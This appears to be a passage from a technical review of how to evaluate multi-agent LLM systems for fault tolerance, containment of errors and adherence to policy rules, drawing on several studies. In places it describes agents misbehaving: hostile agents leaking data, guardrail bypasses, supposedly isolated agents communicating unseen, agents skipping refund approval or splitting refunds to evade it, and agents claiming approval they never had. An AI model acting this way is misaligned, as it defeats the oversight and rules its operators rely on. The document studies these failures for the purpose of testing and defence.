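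Across the 15,882 applied faults, Flat still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The clean-conditional loss was 37% to 62% for Flat, depending on the model, and about 97% for the other two.

These totals depend on the choice of faults. Five of the six fault conditions affected the evidence handoff, where Flat has a second route. Flat's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the other workflows' when the handoff message disappeared, and about 42 points higher when its content changed. When the fault affected the request or the tool result instead, the difference was less than one point, because the worker had not yet sent evidence by either route. Flat's overall lead would have been much smaller if the study had spread its faults evenly across the request, the tool result and the handoff.

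The injected faults usually did not affect the second route, because the copy of the evidence was sent before the fault took effect. In a small follow-up where faults reached every route, Flat failed in all 18 runs.

The scoring also made some failures almost automatic. On tasks that depend on evidence, a run failed if the expected evidence didn't reach the end of the workflow, even if the answer was right. One forum run gave the expected answer but counted as a failure because its message lacked three required fields. This rule is reasonable for a system that must justify its decisions, but it means that a loss of 97% doesn't show that 97% of the answers were wrong.

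**Message position.** On the administrative tasks, the Sequential and Hierarchical workflows often succeeded after losing a tool result but never after losing a handoff, and the traces show why. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 matched runs of these two workflows with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models they tested. After losing a tool result, the agents in 82 runs later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which no agent received another table all failed. After a lost handoff, no agent in any of the 110 runs called a tool again.

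The same fault did less damage when it occurred while the agents were still looking things up. On the forum, software and office tasks, the agents didn't collect the evidence again after losing a request or a tool result, and none of the matched runs succeeded. The outcome depends on whether the agents can still get the information and whether they try, so an evaluator can't predict it from knowing only that a message was lost in the middle of the run.

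**Task.** The most harmful fault also varied between tasks. With the Flat workflow, the failure rates were:

| Task type | Changed content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

A team that tested the software workflow only with changed content would conclude that it was very robust. The contrast probably comes from the workflow's acceptance rules as well as its agents, because a workflow that requires certain fields will reject any message that lacks them.

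### Why one hierarchy was robust and another was not

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

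Hierarchies lost the least, at 5.5 points on average, compared with 10.5 for flat systems and 23.7 for chains. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of these losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under the two methods. One of the chains and one of the flat systems ran only the programming tasks, which suffered most from faulty agents, and this may have widened the gap.

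In the newer study, the hierarchy did as badly as the chain. The apparent conflict comes mostly from the labels:

| Study and label | What the deciding agent receives | Result with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, hierarchical | Several agents' answers to the same subtask | Loses 5.5 points |
| Huang and colleagues, linear | One answer that passes down the chain | Loses 23.7 points |
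| Zhou and colleagues, Hierarchical | One worker's evidence, by one route | 3.2% succeed |
| Zhou and colleagues, Flat | One worker's evidence, by two routes | 53.0% succeed |

Huang and colleagues credit the robustness of their hierarchies to an agent at the top that sees several versions of the answer. In one hierarchy, a judge decides between two debating agents, so if one debater is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's answer. The supervisor in the newer study has only one worker, so it has nothing to compare that worker's evidence with. Both studies are consistent with the view that an extra source of information, rather than a supervisor alone, protects a system.

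The two studies also tested different kinds of redundancy. A second route for the same evidence helps when a message gets lost, but if the worker is wrong, both routes carry the same mistake. Several agents working on the same subtask can correct a faulty worker if they don't all make the same error. Configuration B of the helpdesk has only the first kind of protection. To add the second, the team could have another agent look up the delivery date independently, ideally from a different source.

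Huang and colleagues also found cases where adding errors improved the results. In one programming task, an agent noticed an inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed a bug that was already there. Syntax errors did less harm than errors in meaning, probably because models spot malformed code easily. An evaluator who injects only obvious errors could therefore overestimate a system's robustness.

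Faults in agents that give instructions did more damage than faults in agents that carry them out. In a simulated software company, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. These are single comparisons with small differences, but the other system tested showed the same pattern.

### Faults inside the agents

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, cover a wider range of faults. They define 15 types in seven groups:

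| Group | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't work; loss of critical information |
| Memory | Forgotten observations; too much text for the model's context |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter value; malformed tool call |
| Configuration | Unclear role; blind trust in other agents |
| Instructions | Conflicting requirements; vague requirements |
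| Communication | Message loops; floods of repeated messages; messages to unrelated agents |

They inject these faults by changing prompts, rewriting an agent's output, or rerouting messages. Their robustness score is the share of originally successful tasks that the system still completes with the faults present, essentially 1 minus the clean-conditional loss.

The tests covered three systems. MetaGPT passes programming work down a line of agents that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends wrong answers back for revision. In Camel, one agent instructs another, and in these tests the task was to shop on a simulated website.

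Faults in agents' roles and instructions did the most damage. When Jia and colleagues made an agent's role unclear, MetaGPT kept 24% to 32% of its successes, while Table-Critic kept 79% to 91%. MetaGPT kept none of its successes when an agent trusted others blindly. When a plan contained impossible steps, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44%, but Table-Critic stayed above 89%.

Jia and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to architecture, and conclude that a loop of criticism and revision protects against faults that stop a linear pipeline. This is plausible because the judge in Table-Critic may notice a bad result. But each system ran on its own benchmark, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task. For example, a broken plan may do more harm in writing a program than in reading a table.

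Each result also comes from a single run per task, which makes Camel's robustness scores hard to interpret because it succeeded in only 37.8% of clean runs with GPT-5. If the outcomes of repeated runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, about 31% of Camel's successes (0.5 × 0.622) would fail when rerun without a fault. Its expected robustness score would then be 69% even with no fault. Camel scored 61% to 70% with unclear roles, so those faults may have had little effect. MetaGPT succeeded in 99% of clean runs with GPT-5, so ordinary variation can't explain its collapse.

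Scores for faulty instructions also need careful interpretation, because the evaluator can change the task by introducing the fault. For example, one fault replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". A system that then organises the data some other way hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. It would be fairer to test whether the agents ask for clarification. Jia and colleagues found that some agents noticed the problem but had no way to ask.

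MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes under all three communication faults that Jia and colleagues tested, because its software filters out repeated and irrelevant messages. These faults changed how often messages arrived and who received them but left their content intact, so the result doesn't conflict with the severe losses in the communication-fault study. The term "communication fault" is therefore too vague for a team choosing which faults to inject.

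### Whether a better model helps

Three of these studies compared models, and none found that stronger models were reliably more robust, so switching to a stronger model may not fix a poor robustness score.

In the MCP study, Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model attempted 25 tasks three times with each of three agent frameworks under each of three fault conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. Under the realistic mix of tool faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model finished 91.1% of these runs without a crash or timeout, and the smaller one 95.6%, regardless of answer quality.

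The study measured fault tolerance as the share of its fault-free score that each model kept under faults. The estimated difference was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37 (p = 0.96). The study found no sign that the larger model was more tolerant, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. Judging from the average scores, the models kept only about 40% of their performance, so an improvement of 0.37 would nearly double that share.

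The choice of framework may matter more, though the evidence is also weak. LangChain lost less than the framework that came with the benchmark (p = 0.048, with no correction for multiple tests). But runs with the benchmark's own framework had 8.6 faults on average, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so LangChain may have lost less only because it had fewer faults. All of these systems were single agents, so the results may not carry over to teams.

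Tests of broken tools should score task completion separately from tool use, because an agent can often answer without the tool. An agent with a unit converter ignored it and worked out the answers from memory. An LLM judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using tools appropriately. Whether answering without the tool counts as robustness depends on the application. It may be fine for converting miles to kilometres, but a helpdesk agent that gives a delivery date without consulting the shipping service is making it up.

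Jia and colleagues found that a stronger model can help or hurt, depending on the fault. When they inserted invented facts into MetaGPT, it kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. To test blind trust, they told Table-Critic's judge to accept other agents' work without checking it, then introduced errors into that work. The system kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work anyway. Protecting the judge's prompt is a better remedy than relying on a model to ignore instructions.

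In the communication-fault study, changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while changing the topology to Flat rescued 19% to 27%. Most of those faults hit the place where Flat has a second route. A better model can't recover evidence that never reaches it, but it might help more with faults that leave clues in the text.

### Searching for the worst case

The success curve depends on a search for damaging disturbances. Paduraru and colleagues define the target as the cheapest disturbance that makes a run violate a trace contract:

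*δ*\* = the *δ* with the lowest cost for which the run fails.

If the smallest disturbance found to cause failure on a task has size 1 under configuration A and 1.75 under B, then B needed a larger disturbance to fail. Evaluators can search for such disturbances by trying them at random, keeping and modifying the most damaging ones, or training a model to choose them. They can also choose each disturbance during a run, after seeing which contracts passed or failed. This helps find failures that develop in stages, such as when an agent first drifts from its role and later misuses its permissions.

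A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of robustness, because the number of possible combinations of disturbances grows very quickly. With 8 steps and 10 possible disturbances at each, there are 80 single disturbances, 2,800 pairs and 56,000 sets of three. Testing 200 sets of three would cover less than 0.4% of them. A search can also miss a failure by chance, even when it tests the disturbance that causes it. If a disturbance breaks the system in 20% of runs, the probability that five trials all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

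If the 200 disturbances were drawn independently at random and none caused a failure, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of disturbances drawn the same way would cause one. This bound describes typical disturbances from the list, and the worst one could still be among those not tested. The bound doesn't hold for a guided search, because each trial depends on the earlier ones.

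The success curve is therefore optimistic, because a better search could lower it but not raise it, apart from noise. The evaluator should publish the search method and number of trials next to the curve.

One way to search more widely is to look for behaviour that the tests haven't yet produced. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, adapt coverage-guided fuzzing, a method from software testing that changes the inputs repeatedly and favours changes that reach new parts of a program. For agents, the relevant parts are behaviours:

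1. A language model reads the system's source code and lists what each agent should do and the valid orders in which agents can act.
2. The tool runs the system and records which of these behaviours occurred.
3. It changes the model, the temperature or the starting order of the agents, and runs the system again.
4. If a change produces a new behaviour, the tool becomes more likely to use that kind of change again.
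5. One language model compares the logs with the list to find failures, and a second checks its findings.

The tool checks for four kinds of failure. An agent can do its task wrongly, misuse a tool, or act out of order, and the system can stop too early or too late. One of the tested applications, which makes short videos, had settings that didn't allow an agent to speak twice in a row. After the director agent had produced the video, it couldn't send the message that would end the run, so the agents kept going in a loop.

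Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications. Their tool covered 96.9% of the valid sequences of agents, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing fuzzing tools. Coverage of individual agents' behaviours was nearly the same, at 91.1% and 90.1%. The paper's abstract reports 56 previously unknown failures, but its introduction reports 61 failures plus 5 crashes. The existing tools found only 2 to 6 crashes, but they were not designed to detect an agent doing the wrong task.

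High coverage doesn't guarantee robustness. A language model wrote the list of behaviours, so the 96.9% excludes any sequence the model failed to list. The search also rewards new behaviour rather than damage, and it changes the models and their settings, which varies the configuration *κ* instead of the disturbance *δ*. The search is a good way to find bugs before a comparison, but the number it finds doesn't measure how well a fixed configuration withstands a lost message or a broken tool.

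### Hostile agents

The most demanding tests assume that one of the agents is working against the system. Each run then needs two results: whether the system did the task, and whether it prevented the harm, such as a leak of private data. For the helpdesk, 100 runs with a hostile agent might look like this:

| Illustration | Harm prevented | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | 50 | 20 |
| Task not done | 25 | 5 |

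In 100 runs, the system did the task in 70 and prevented the harm in 75, but it did both in only 50. That last number can't be worked out from the two separate rates, which are consistent with anything from 45 to 70. The evaluator should therefore report the number of runs for each of the four combinations of outcomes, and also test the system without a hostile agent to see how much ordinary work its defences prevent.

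A "Byzantine fault" is one in which a component can behave in any way, including giving different answers to different recipients. A classic theorem shows that if *f* components are Byzantine and messages carry no signatures, guaranteed agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 components in total, so tolerating one hostile agent requires at least four agents in total.

To see why three agents are too few, suppose that two honest agents and one hostile agent must agree on whether to issue a refund. The hostile agent tells one honest agent that it supports the refund and tells the other that it opposes it. When the honest agents compare what they heard, their accounts conflict, and neither can tell which of the other two agents is lying. A fourth agent provides enough extra reports for the honest agents to agree.

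The theorem is only a starting point for language-model agents. It assumes that honest components follow the protocol exactly, but a model can abandon a correct answer after reading a confident message. It also guarantees only that honest components agree, not that they are correct, and agents that share a model may agree on the same mistake. An evaluator therefore has to test the system with zero, one and two hostile agents, and record separately whether the other agents agree, whether they are correct, and whether they finish within the step limit.

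Voting wouldn't help the current helpdesk, because no two agents do the same job. If the shipping agent were hostile, configuration A couldn't detect a false delivery date. Under B, the drafting agent could compare the shipping agent's message with the shipping service's original response in shared memory, as long as the shipping agent couldn't change that copy.

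## Measuring whether faults are contained

Clean-conditional loss counts the runs that a fault ruined. It doesn't show whether the system detected the fault in the runs that still succeeded, or how far the damage spread before something stopped it. To find out, the evaluator has to follow each fault through the trace, from the step where it enters to the final output.

### The containment condition

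Paduraru and colleagues count a fault as contained if the system detects it within one time window, acts on it within a second, and still ends with an output that satisfies its contracts. For a fault at step *t*, with windows of *w* and *w*′ steps, the condition is:

- a detection at some step *t*′, where *t* ≤ *t*′ ≤ *t* + *w*;
- a mitigation at some step *t*″, where *t*′ ≤ *t*″ ≤ *t*′ + *w*′;
- no violated trace contract, and no violated step contract on the final output.

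Detection means the system recognises the fault and records it in the trace. Mitigation can be a retry, a switch to another service, a new plan, a request for clarification or a handover to a human. The containment rate is the share of injected faults that meet the whole condition.

A detection can fall within the first window, *w*, and still come after an irreversible action. In the helpdesk trace, the shipping agent's message loses the delivery date at step 5, and the drafting agent emails the customer at step 6. If *w* is 2, a detection at step 7 counts as in time, although the email has already gone. If the system then sends a correction and no contract covers the first email, the fault counts as contained. It's safer to require detection before the first irreversible action that relies on the faulty information, however many steps away that is.

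Suppose the evaluator injects one fault into each of 500 helpdesk runs per configuration, using a mix of timeouts, outdated records and incomplete messages.

| Illustration | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 500 | 500 |
| Detected in time | 250 | 430 |
| Also mitigated in time | 175 | 400 |
| Also within contracts at the end | 125 (25%) | 350 (70%) |

Given the correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, each rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The table also shows that A misses 250 faults, notices another 75 but fails to act on them, and acts on another 50 without saving the output. B's counts for the same failures are 70, 30 and 50. Better detection therefore accounts for 180 of the 225 extra faults that B contains, so a team improving A should start with detection.

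### Masked faults and safe stops

The containment rate is misleading in two situations. The first is when a second path hides the fault. If the shipping agent's message has no date, B's drafting agent may read the date from shared memory without noticing that anything is missing. The customer then gets the right answer, but the fault still counts as uncontained because no agent detected it.

This strictness is justified because a masked fault gives no warning, so nobody repairs the first path, and the next fault on the second path reaches the customer. In an extreme case from one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the Flat workflow, which has a second route for evidence, succeeded in every faulted run, yet an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. But a rate that treats these runs like runs with a wrong answer hides the fact that the second route protected the result.

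The other situation is a system that stops whenever anything looks odd. A handover to a human counts as mitigation, and a message such as "a colleague will contact you" probably violates no contract. A helpdesk that handed over every email could contain 100% of its faults while answering no customers. It would also stop in clean runs, so the evaluator should run fault detection on those too and report the false alarms.

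I would replace the single rate with four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | A (illustration) | B (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected recovery | The system handled the fault in time and finished the task | 90 | 230 |
| Masking | It finished the task correctly without handling the fault in time | 40 | 60 |
| Safe stop | It handled the fault in time by stopping or handing over | 35 | 120 |
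| Harmful spread | The output was wrong, a contract failed, or the task failed unnoticed | 335 | 90 |

Contained faults are those that end in a detected recovery or a safe stop, provided the contracts catch every wrong answer. If no contract covers delivery dates, for example, a reply with the wrong date can be counted as contained. A team can therefore raise its containment rate by writing fewer contracts.

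B contains 70% of its faults but finishes the task in only 58% of these runs, because 120 customers have to wait for a human. Whether that's acceptable depends on how many people are available to help them.

Harmful spread covers both a late delivery estimate and a leaked address. To separate poor service from breaches of privacy or safety, Paduraru and colleagues also propose reporting residual harm, meaning whether the final response after a fault violates a contract that matters for policy.

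### Failures that give no signal

Detection is hardest when a damaged message still looks normal. The share of silent failures in the communication-fault study, 20.7% overall, varied greatly with the type of fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

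Unlike an incomplete message, a lost one usually causes a timeout or another visible symptom. Incomplete messages caused 69.6% of all silent failures, so injecting fewer of them would have made the overall figure for silent failures much lower.

The figures cover only the failures with complete detection records, about two-thirds of all failures. Some of these failures are runs that gave the right answer but were missing evidence.

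A second route for evidence prevents mostly visible failures. Among matched runs with complete records, 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs failed silently. Flat had far fewer failures overall, so 51.6% of its failures were silent, compared with 18.6% for Sequential. A team that adds shared memory to the helpdesk may therefore find its remaining failures harder to notice than the old ones.

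Zhou and colleagues don't report a containment rate, and one can't be calculated from their data. They recorded in their traces whether a system responded to a fault, but caution that a response doesn't establish that the system detected the fault, corrected it and restored the correct state.

### Matching the protection to the fault

They also tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends messages that don't arrive and ignores duplicates. Evidence protection checks that the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

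Without protection, 106 runs failed. Execution protection alone prevented 67.9% of these failures and evidence protection alone prevented the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but barely helped with bad evidence. Checking the evidence raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of it was missing, and from 50% to 100% when its identity was corrupted. Using both together gave 100% success under all five faults tested.

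The split arises because resending a message that has lost its delivery date just sends another message without the date. To recover the date, an agent has to go back to the shipping service. Fetching the evidence again can't undo a duplicate refund, though, so the helpdesk would need both protections.

Perfect scores on a few fault types don't mean that the protection always works. On a set of forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% with incomplete evidence and from 33.3% to 77.8% with changed evidence. Clean runs also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the protection removed the damage from the faults but didn't fix tasks that the agents failed even without faults.

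Recovery also depends on a clean route back to the source. Another experiment corrupted the evidence on more and more routes, with 18 runs in each condition:

| Corrupted routes | Sequential: successes without → with protection | Flat: successes without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| All routes for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

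An evaluator who corrupted only the first handoff would conclude that protection makes Sequential as reliable as Flat. A containment test should therefore include faults that persist during recovery. For example, if the shipping service's database is wrong, asking the service again returns the same wrong date.

The check itself added little overhead. Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check, instead of in every run, avoided two web requests per clean run, or 13% to 15% of the total, without reducing success.

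### Diagnosing a fault from its trace

Because resending and fetching again fix different faults, a system needs some idea of what went wrong before it can choose a mitigation. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can identify what went wrong from a trace. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, which write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and help with recruitment. Each system ran on five inputs, once with each of ten types of fault and once without a fault per input, giving 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones.

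The faults included broken and slow tools, corrupted results, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and guardrail bypasses, in which a safety check approves a request it should block. Zhang and colleagues removed all signs of the injection from the traces, then asked five models to name the type of fault and the component responsible. Four were Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fifth was the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro.

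DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, but its first guess at the type of fault was right in only 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the traces where a single component was responsible, and got both right in 22%.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of fault. When a tool returned an explicit error, DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right type among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 traces. For guardrail bypasses, no model did so in more than 1 of 25. The models usually labeled these traces clean, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one unless the reader knows the policy.

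Giving the models a clean trace of the same task helped them identify faults that change something measurable. With the clean trace, the 14-billion-parameter model included the right fault type in its top three guesses more often, by 55 percentage points for oversized outputs and 35 for slow tools. The clean trace didn't help with guardrail bypasses, because the guardrail approved the request in that trace too.

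These results probably understate how well a real system could detect faults. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any rule-based detector, and they gave the models no examples or special training. One fault made an agent repeat the same call at least three times. DeepSeek-v4-pro included this fault in its top three in only 2 of 25 traces, even though the traces listed the number of repeats. A few lines of code could count the repeats and raise an alarm. It makes sense to use code for timeouts, repeats and missing fields, and the language model for faults that depend on meaning.

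The benchmark also shows why false alarms matter. The smallest model identified the most oversized outputs, 8 of 25, but it labelled only 1 of the 25 clean traces as clean. It reported that fault in many traces that didn't have it. In a helpdesk, a detector like this would send almost every customer to a human.

### Tracing unsupported claims

The four outcomes describe how a run ended, but two runs with the same outcome can differ in how far an error spread. Paduraru and colleagues measure this by splitting the final response into claims and checking each against the evidence in the trace. The unsupported-claim rate is the share of claims that lack sufficient evidence. The propagation rate is the share of claims that lack sufficient evidence and that a later step uses.

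Suppose the helpdesk's email to a customer contains eight claims, and the trace supports six of them. The two unsupported claims are that the parcel will arrive on 12 May and that the courier will phone first. The ticket agent then writes "due 12 May" in the customer database, so the system has acted on one of them.

unsupported-claim rate = 2/8 = 25%

propagation rate = 1/8 = 12.5%

Both rates fall if the email includes more supported claims. Adding 8, such as the customer's name and order number, would halve both rates, although the customer would still get the wrong date. The evaluator should therefore also report the counts and the share of unsupported claims that the system acted on, which is 1 in 2 here.

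The larger problem is that the claims come only from the final response. For example, the customer lookup agent might wrongly report that the customer pays for priority service, leading the shipping agent to book a free replacement. If the email never mentions priority service, neither rate includes the error, even though it costs the company money. The final response also comes near the end of a run, so few later steps could use its claims.

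To catch such errors, the evaluator also has to extract claims from every message between agents. Each distinct claim needs a list of the steps that relied on it, and an ID so that the evaluator counts it once even if five agents repeat it.

*From Spark to Fire* usefully distinguishes adopting a false claim from mentioning it. An agent adopts the claim if its output asserts it, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. An agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it hasn't adopted it.

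The evaluator also has to distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. If the shipping service returns an outdated record, the trace supports the wrong date, and neither rate counts the error. To find it, the evaluator must compare the reported date with the true one, which is known in a planned test but usually not in a real deployment.

### Predicting how far an error spreads

Following every claim in every run takes a lot of work. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how each agent responds to errors and use this to predict how errors affect the whole system. Their model, REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one with an injected error. An LLM judge scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. The judge's reliability needs to be checked separately.

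For a chain of three agents and one type of error, the model works like this. Let *z* be the size of the change at the source. Agent 1's input changes by *b*₁*z*, and the agent passes on a fraction *m*₁ of that change, so its output changes by *m*₁*b*₁*z*. The message carries a fraction *a*₂ of this into agent 2's input, and agent 2 passes on a fraction *m*₂. After the same two steps for agent 3, the final output changes by

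*y* = *m*₃*a*₃*m*₂*a*₂*m*₁*b*₁*z*.

If agents 2 and 3 also read the faulty source directly, the error has two more ways to reach the output:

*y* = (*m*₃*a*₃*m*₂*a*₂*m*₁*b*₁ + *m*₃*a*₃*m*₂*b*₂ + *m*₃*b*₃)*z*.

Suppose every *m* is 0.6, every *a* is 0.8, *b*₁ is 1, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ are 0.5. If only agent 1 sees the error, the final output changes by 0.14*z*. If all three see it, the change is 0.14*z* + 0.14*z* + 0.30*z* = 0.58*z*, about four times as large. More than half of that comes from agent 3 reading the source directly, because no other agent can weaken the error first.

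The full model tracks four types of error: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant content. Each fraction becomes a matrix, because one type of error in the input can cause another in the output. Yu and colleagues estimate the matrices from paired runs on one set of questions and use them to make predictions for another. For networks more complicated than a chain, they add the contributions of all paths from the source to the output.

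Their experiments with six workflows and three Qwen models show the same pattern as the illustration. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy on questions requiring several facts fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The two cases differ in the amount of error as well as its location, and in the second case the other agents still had the correct text.

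REPA ranked the conditions well by how strongly the final output changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured spread (1 would be a perfect ranking). A simpler model that predicted the output directly from the source, without the agents in between, had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

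An evaluator could therefore use REPA to decide which configurations and entry points to test first, but not to estimate a containment rate. REPA predicts how much the content changes, and a large change can be harmless while one wrong digit in a date is not. The model is also linear, so doubling the error at the source doubles the predicted effect, but real agents may well accept a subtle error and reject an obvious one.

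The same paired measurements can help locate a fault. When Yu and colleagues disabled the first agent in a workflow, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at how much each agent had changed. This task was easier than AgentChaosBench, where the figure was 31%, because REPA had a healthy run for comparison and needed to find only one kind of fault.

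### Whether errors grow or fade

Two studies of errors passing between agents seem to reach opposite conclusions. *From Spark to Fire* found that a single error usually took over the whole system. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors faded as agents revised one another's answers.

*From Spark to Fire* planted one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some systems with an agent assigned to review the work.

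The study models this like the spread of an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error persuades each agent that reads its output with probability *β*, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability *δ*. If an agent reads messages from *k* others that have all adopted the error, the chance that it does too is

1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ.

In a network where all the agents talk to each other, the fitted *β* was only 0.37, but three such messages would still persuade an agent 75% of the time. In a chain, *β* was 0.92. If that value applied to the helpdesk, where each agent acts once, an error from the first agent would reach the fifth with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

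As an early warning, the study also proposes checking whether *βρ* > *δ*, in which case an error should grow. Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly messages feed back through it. The test fails for a chain that only passes messages forward, because without feedback *ρ* is zero and the test never predicts growth, even though an error can still reach the last agent.

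How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it enters. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started in that agent reached every agent. When the error started in a worker, the infection rates were 9.7% and 15.9%. A containment rate averaged over both entry points would depend mostly on how many faults the evaluator put in each, so it's better to report a separate rate for each entry point.

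The evidence that early correction matters is weaker. Agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it has to rise with the delay. It doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains on general-knowledge topics, in which each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a ratio of 0.644. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The main results don't track individual planted errors.

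Answers became both less hallucinated and less accurate, possibly because later agents removed or softened specific claims, some of which were true. The hallucination score is also an average over the claims in an answer, so adding safe, well-supported statements lowers it even if the original error remains. Part of the score penalises any resemblance to typical hallucinations, and that penalty never reaches zero, so a score of 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims were false.

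The two findings are compatible because the agents were dealing with different kinds of error. A model can often correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its own knowledge, but it can't know whether a company has moved its data. The planted notice was also part of an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. Errors about delivery dates and refunds are more like the planted notice, so the helpdesk team shouldn't expect its agents to correct them by rereading each other's work with nothing to check it against.

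*From Spark to Fire* tests a defence along these lines. A program splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends claims that contradict the record back for correction, and either checks uncertain claims or labels them as unverified. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A team that tries this should also count the correct claims that the program blocks.

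The ratio of 0.644 isn't comparable with the 17.2-fold error amplification in the scaling study, which doesn't measure the content of answers.

All these measurements depend on the evaluator knowing which agents can communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident the month before in which OpenAI agents that were assumed to be isolated had been communicating. If that happens in a containment test, a fault injected into one agent can reach others by a route that the trace doesn't show, and a clean run may no longer be a valid control. Repeated runs that influence each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Evaluators should therefore test the isolation before relying on it.

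## Measuring adherence to governance rules

Agents can break rules even when no fault has occurred. For example, an agent might issue a refund without approval because that is the quickest way to finish the task. To count such violations, the evaluator must first turn the organisation's written policy into tests.

### From a written policy to a test

Suppose the invented helpdesk's policy reads: "Protect customers' data, get approval for large refunds, and keep replies short." A program can't check that sentence as it stands, so the team works through four steps:

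1. Split the policy into single rules that a run can break separately.
2. State when each rule applies.
3. Decide what in the trace would show that the agents kept it.
4. Mark it as a hard rule, which no run may break, or as a preference, which agents can trade off against other goals.

Short replies are a preference. The other two rules are hard:

| Illustration | Privacy rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
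| Rule | An email must not contain another customer's personal data | Refunds of more than $100 need a manager's approval |
| Applies when | An agent emails a customer | Refunds on one order total more than $100 |
| Evidence of compliance | Any name, address or phone number in the email that appears in the customer database also appears in the recipient's own record | The approval system holds an unused approval for that order, covering the full amount and dated before the refund |

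The details of the approval rule close some easy loopholes. If the rule applied to each refund separately, an agent could avoid it by splitting a $180 refund into two of $90. If any earlier approval counted, an agent could pay $210 at step 6 after a manager had approved only $120 at step 4. An agent's message that "the manager agreed" isn't evidence of approval, because the agent may have made it up.

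The privacy test is less complete because it catches only personal data that exactly matches a record. A person or an LLM judge has to look for other identifying details, such as "the lady at number 14". The team also needs to decide whether a reply may name the neighbour who took in a parcel, because an ambiguous policy can make correct agents look wrong.

### Violation rate, rule profile and compliant success

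The violation rate is the share of runs that break at least one hard rule. Deployers can use it to estimate how often to expect a breach. In the illustration, A breaks a rule in 60 of 500 runs (12%) and B in 10 (2%). With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 10-point gap is uncertain by about 5 points at most, so it is too large to be chance.

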